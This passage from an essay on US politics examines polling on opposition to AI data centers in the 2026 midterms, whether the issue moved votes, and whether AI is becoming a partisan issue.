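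It is also unclear what the 56 percent were worried about. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (Reason and CBS News, 2026) describes the exit-poll question as being about "AI data centers", which is narrower than AI. Poll results also differ on why people dislike the buildings. In a January 2026 POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults, the top concerns were higher electricity prices and blackouts, although adults under 25 put job losses first (Plautz and Marshall, *What do people know about data centers?*, 2026). In April, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reported that people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community. Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless", and some participants worried about surveillance.

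Fear of catastrophe probably explains little of the opposition to local data centers. Between early spring and summer 2026, that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in Annenberg's surveys, while views of AI's effect on the country barely changed. Heavy AI users were much more optimistic about AI than nonusers, yet 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. If people saw data centers mainly as a symbol of dangerous AI, their opinions of data centers and of AI should move together.

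Many voters did change sides in 2026. The Republican lead among people without college degrees fell from 13 points in the 2024 House vote to 2, and Latino men moved 27 points toward Democrats, according to *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026). But the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 79,500 people, points to causes other than AI. Forty-four percent said they meant their House vote to oppose Trump, about two-thirds said his policies had made the economy worse, and roughly a third called the Iran war a crucial factor. White evangelicals, whose leaders include some of the most outspoken conservatives on AI, barely moved. And nobody can tell after one election whether the new pattern will last, as Key's definition requires.

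CBS News reported that most people who opposed data centers backed Democrats, and took this as a sign that the issue had helped the party. But the same result could occur if data centers hadn't changed any votes. Suppose Democrats win 53 to 47, and 69 percent of their voters and 54 percent of Republican voters oppose a local data center, as in Annenberg's survey. Democrats then receive 59 percent of opponents' votes because they have more voters and those voters are more likely to oppose data centers. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a local data center but predominantly voted Republican anyway.

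### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Democrats are trying to make it a realignment of voters. Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans over AI in several House races, and the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the subject, so they may want to check the result against an independent poll.

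Republicans have quickly backed away from data centers. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promoted his state as a center for AI but paused data center construction shortly before the election, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. He lost his race. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that candidates could no longer stand out by opposing them. Democrats may also have used these ads most in districts that were hard to win.

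The POLITICO poll is a rough test of whether Trump's name changes opinion. Asked about a plan to build more data centers in the United States, 61 percent of Trump voters and 49 percent of Harris voters supported it. When the question described a push by Trump to build data centers to develop AI models, support among Harris voters fell to 28 percent. Among people undecided about the midterms, it fell from 36 to 15 percent.

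The POLITICO poll didn't isolate Trump's effect, because its second question added AI as well as Trump. But Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) tested the mention of AI separately and found that it lowered national support by only two points, from 37 to 35 percent, so most of the drop in the POLITICO poll was probably due to Trump. The size of his effect is uncertain, because the two polls were taken three months apart and used different wording. A similar test on frontier-model safety, with a Democrat's name as well as Trump's, would be more informative about the issue AI safety advocates care about.

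For now, few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, according to Ortutay and Sanders, although 67 percent disapprove of Trump's performance on it. Local votes on data centers also crossed party lines. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford told a *Newsweek* panel that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas that restricted data centers. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer who supports Trump and calls himself a "hard-core" Republican, is suing to stop a data center next to his land and has found new allies. "Now, I don't care what affiliation you are," he told Mickle.

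*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedies they propose, who lobbies for those remedies, and which existing policy area the issue joins. The study draws on a survey of 129 state legislative offices and case studies of early AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Sponsors often won support from both parties by attaching AI to a subject on which the parties already cooperated, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted responded, so the survey is less convincing than the case studies. The account still helps explain why bills on children's chatbots pass almost unanimously, while Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination drew AI into an older fight over race.

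Elections can also divide the parties on an issue without changing anyone's mind. The Democratic wave of 1958 did this on civil rights by replacing some Republicans who had supported civil rights legislation. In 2026 another wave removed Republicans such as Susan Collins, who had opposed the moratorium, and brought in Democrats who had campaigned against the AI industry. If the remaining Republicans mostly follow Trump, voters will see a clearer difference between the parties on AI in 2028 than in 2026.
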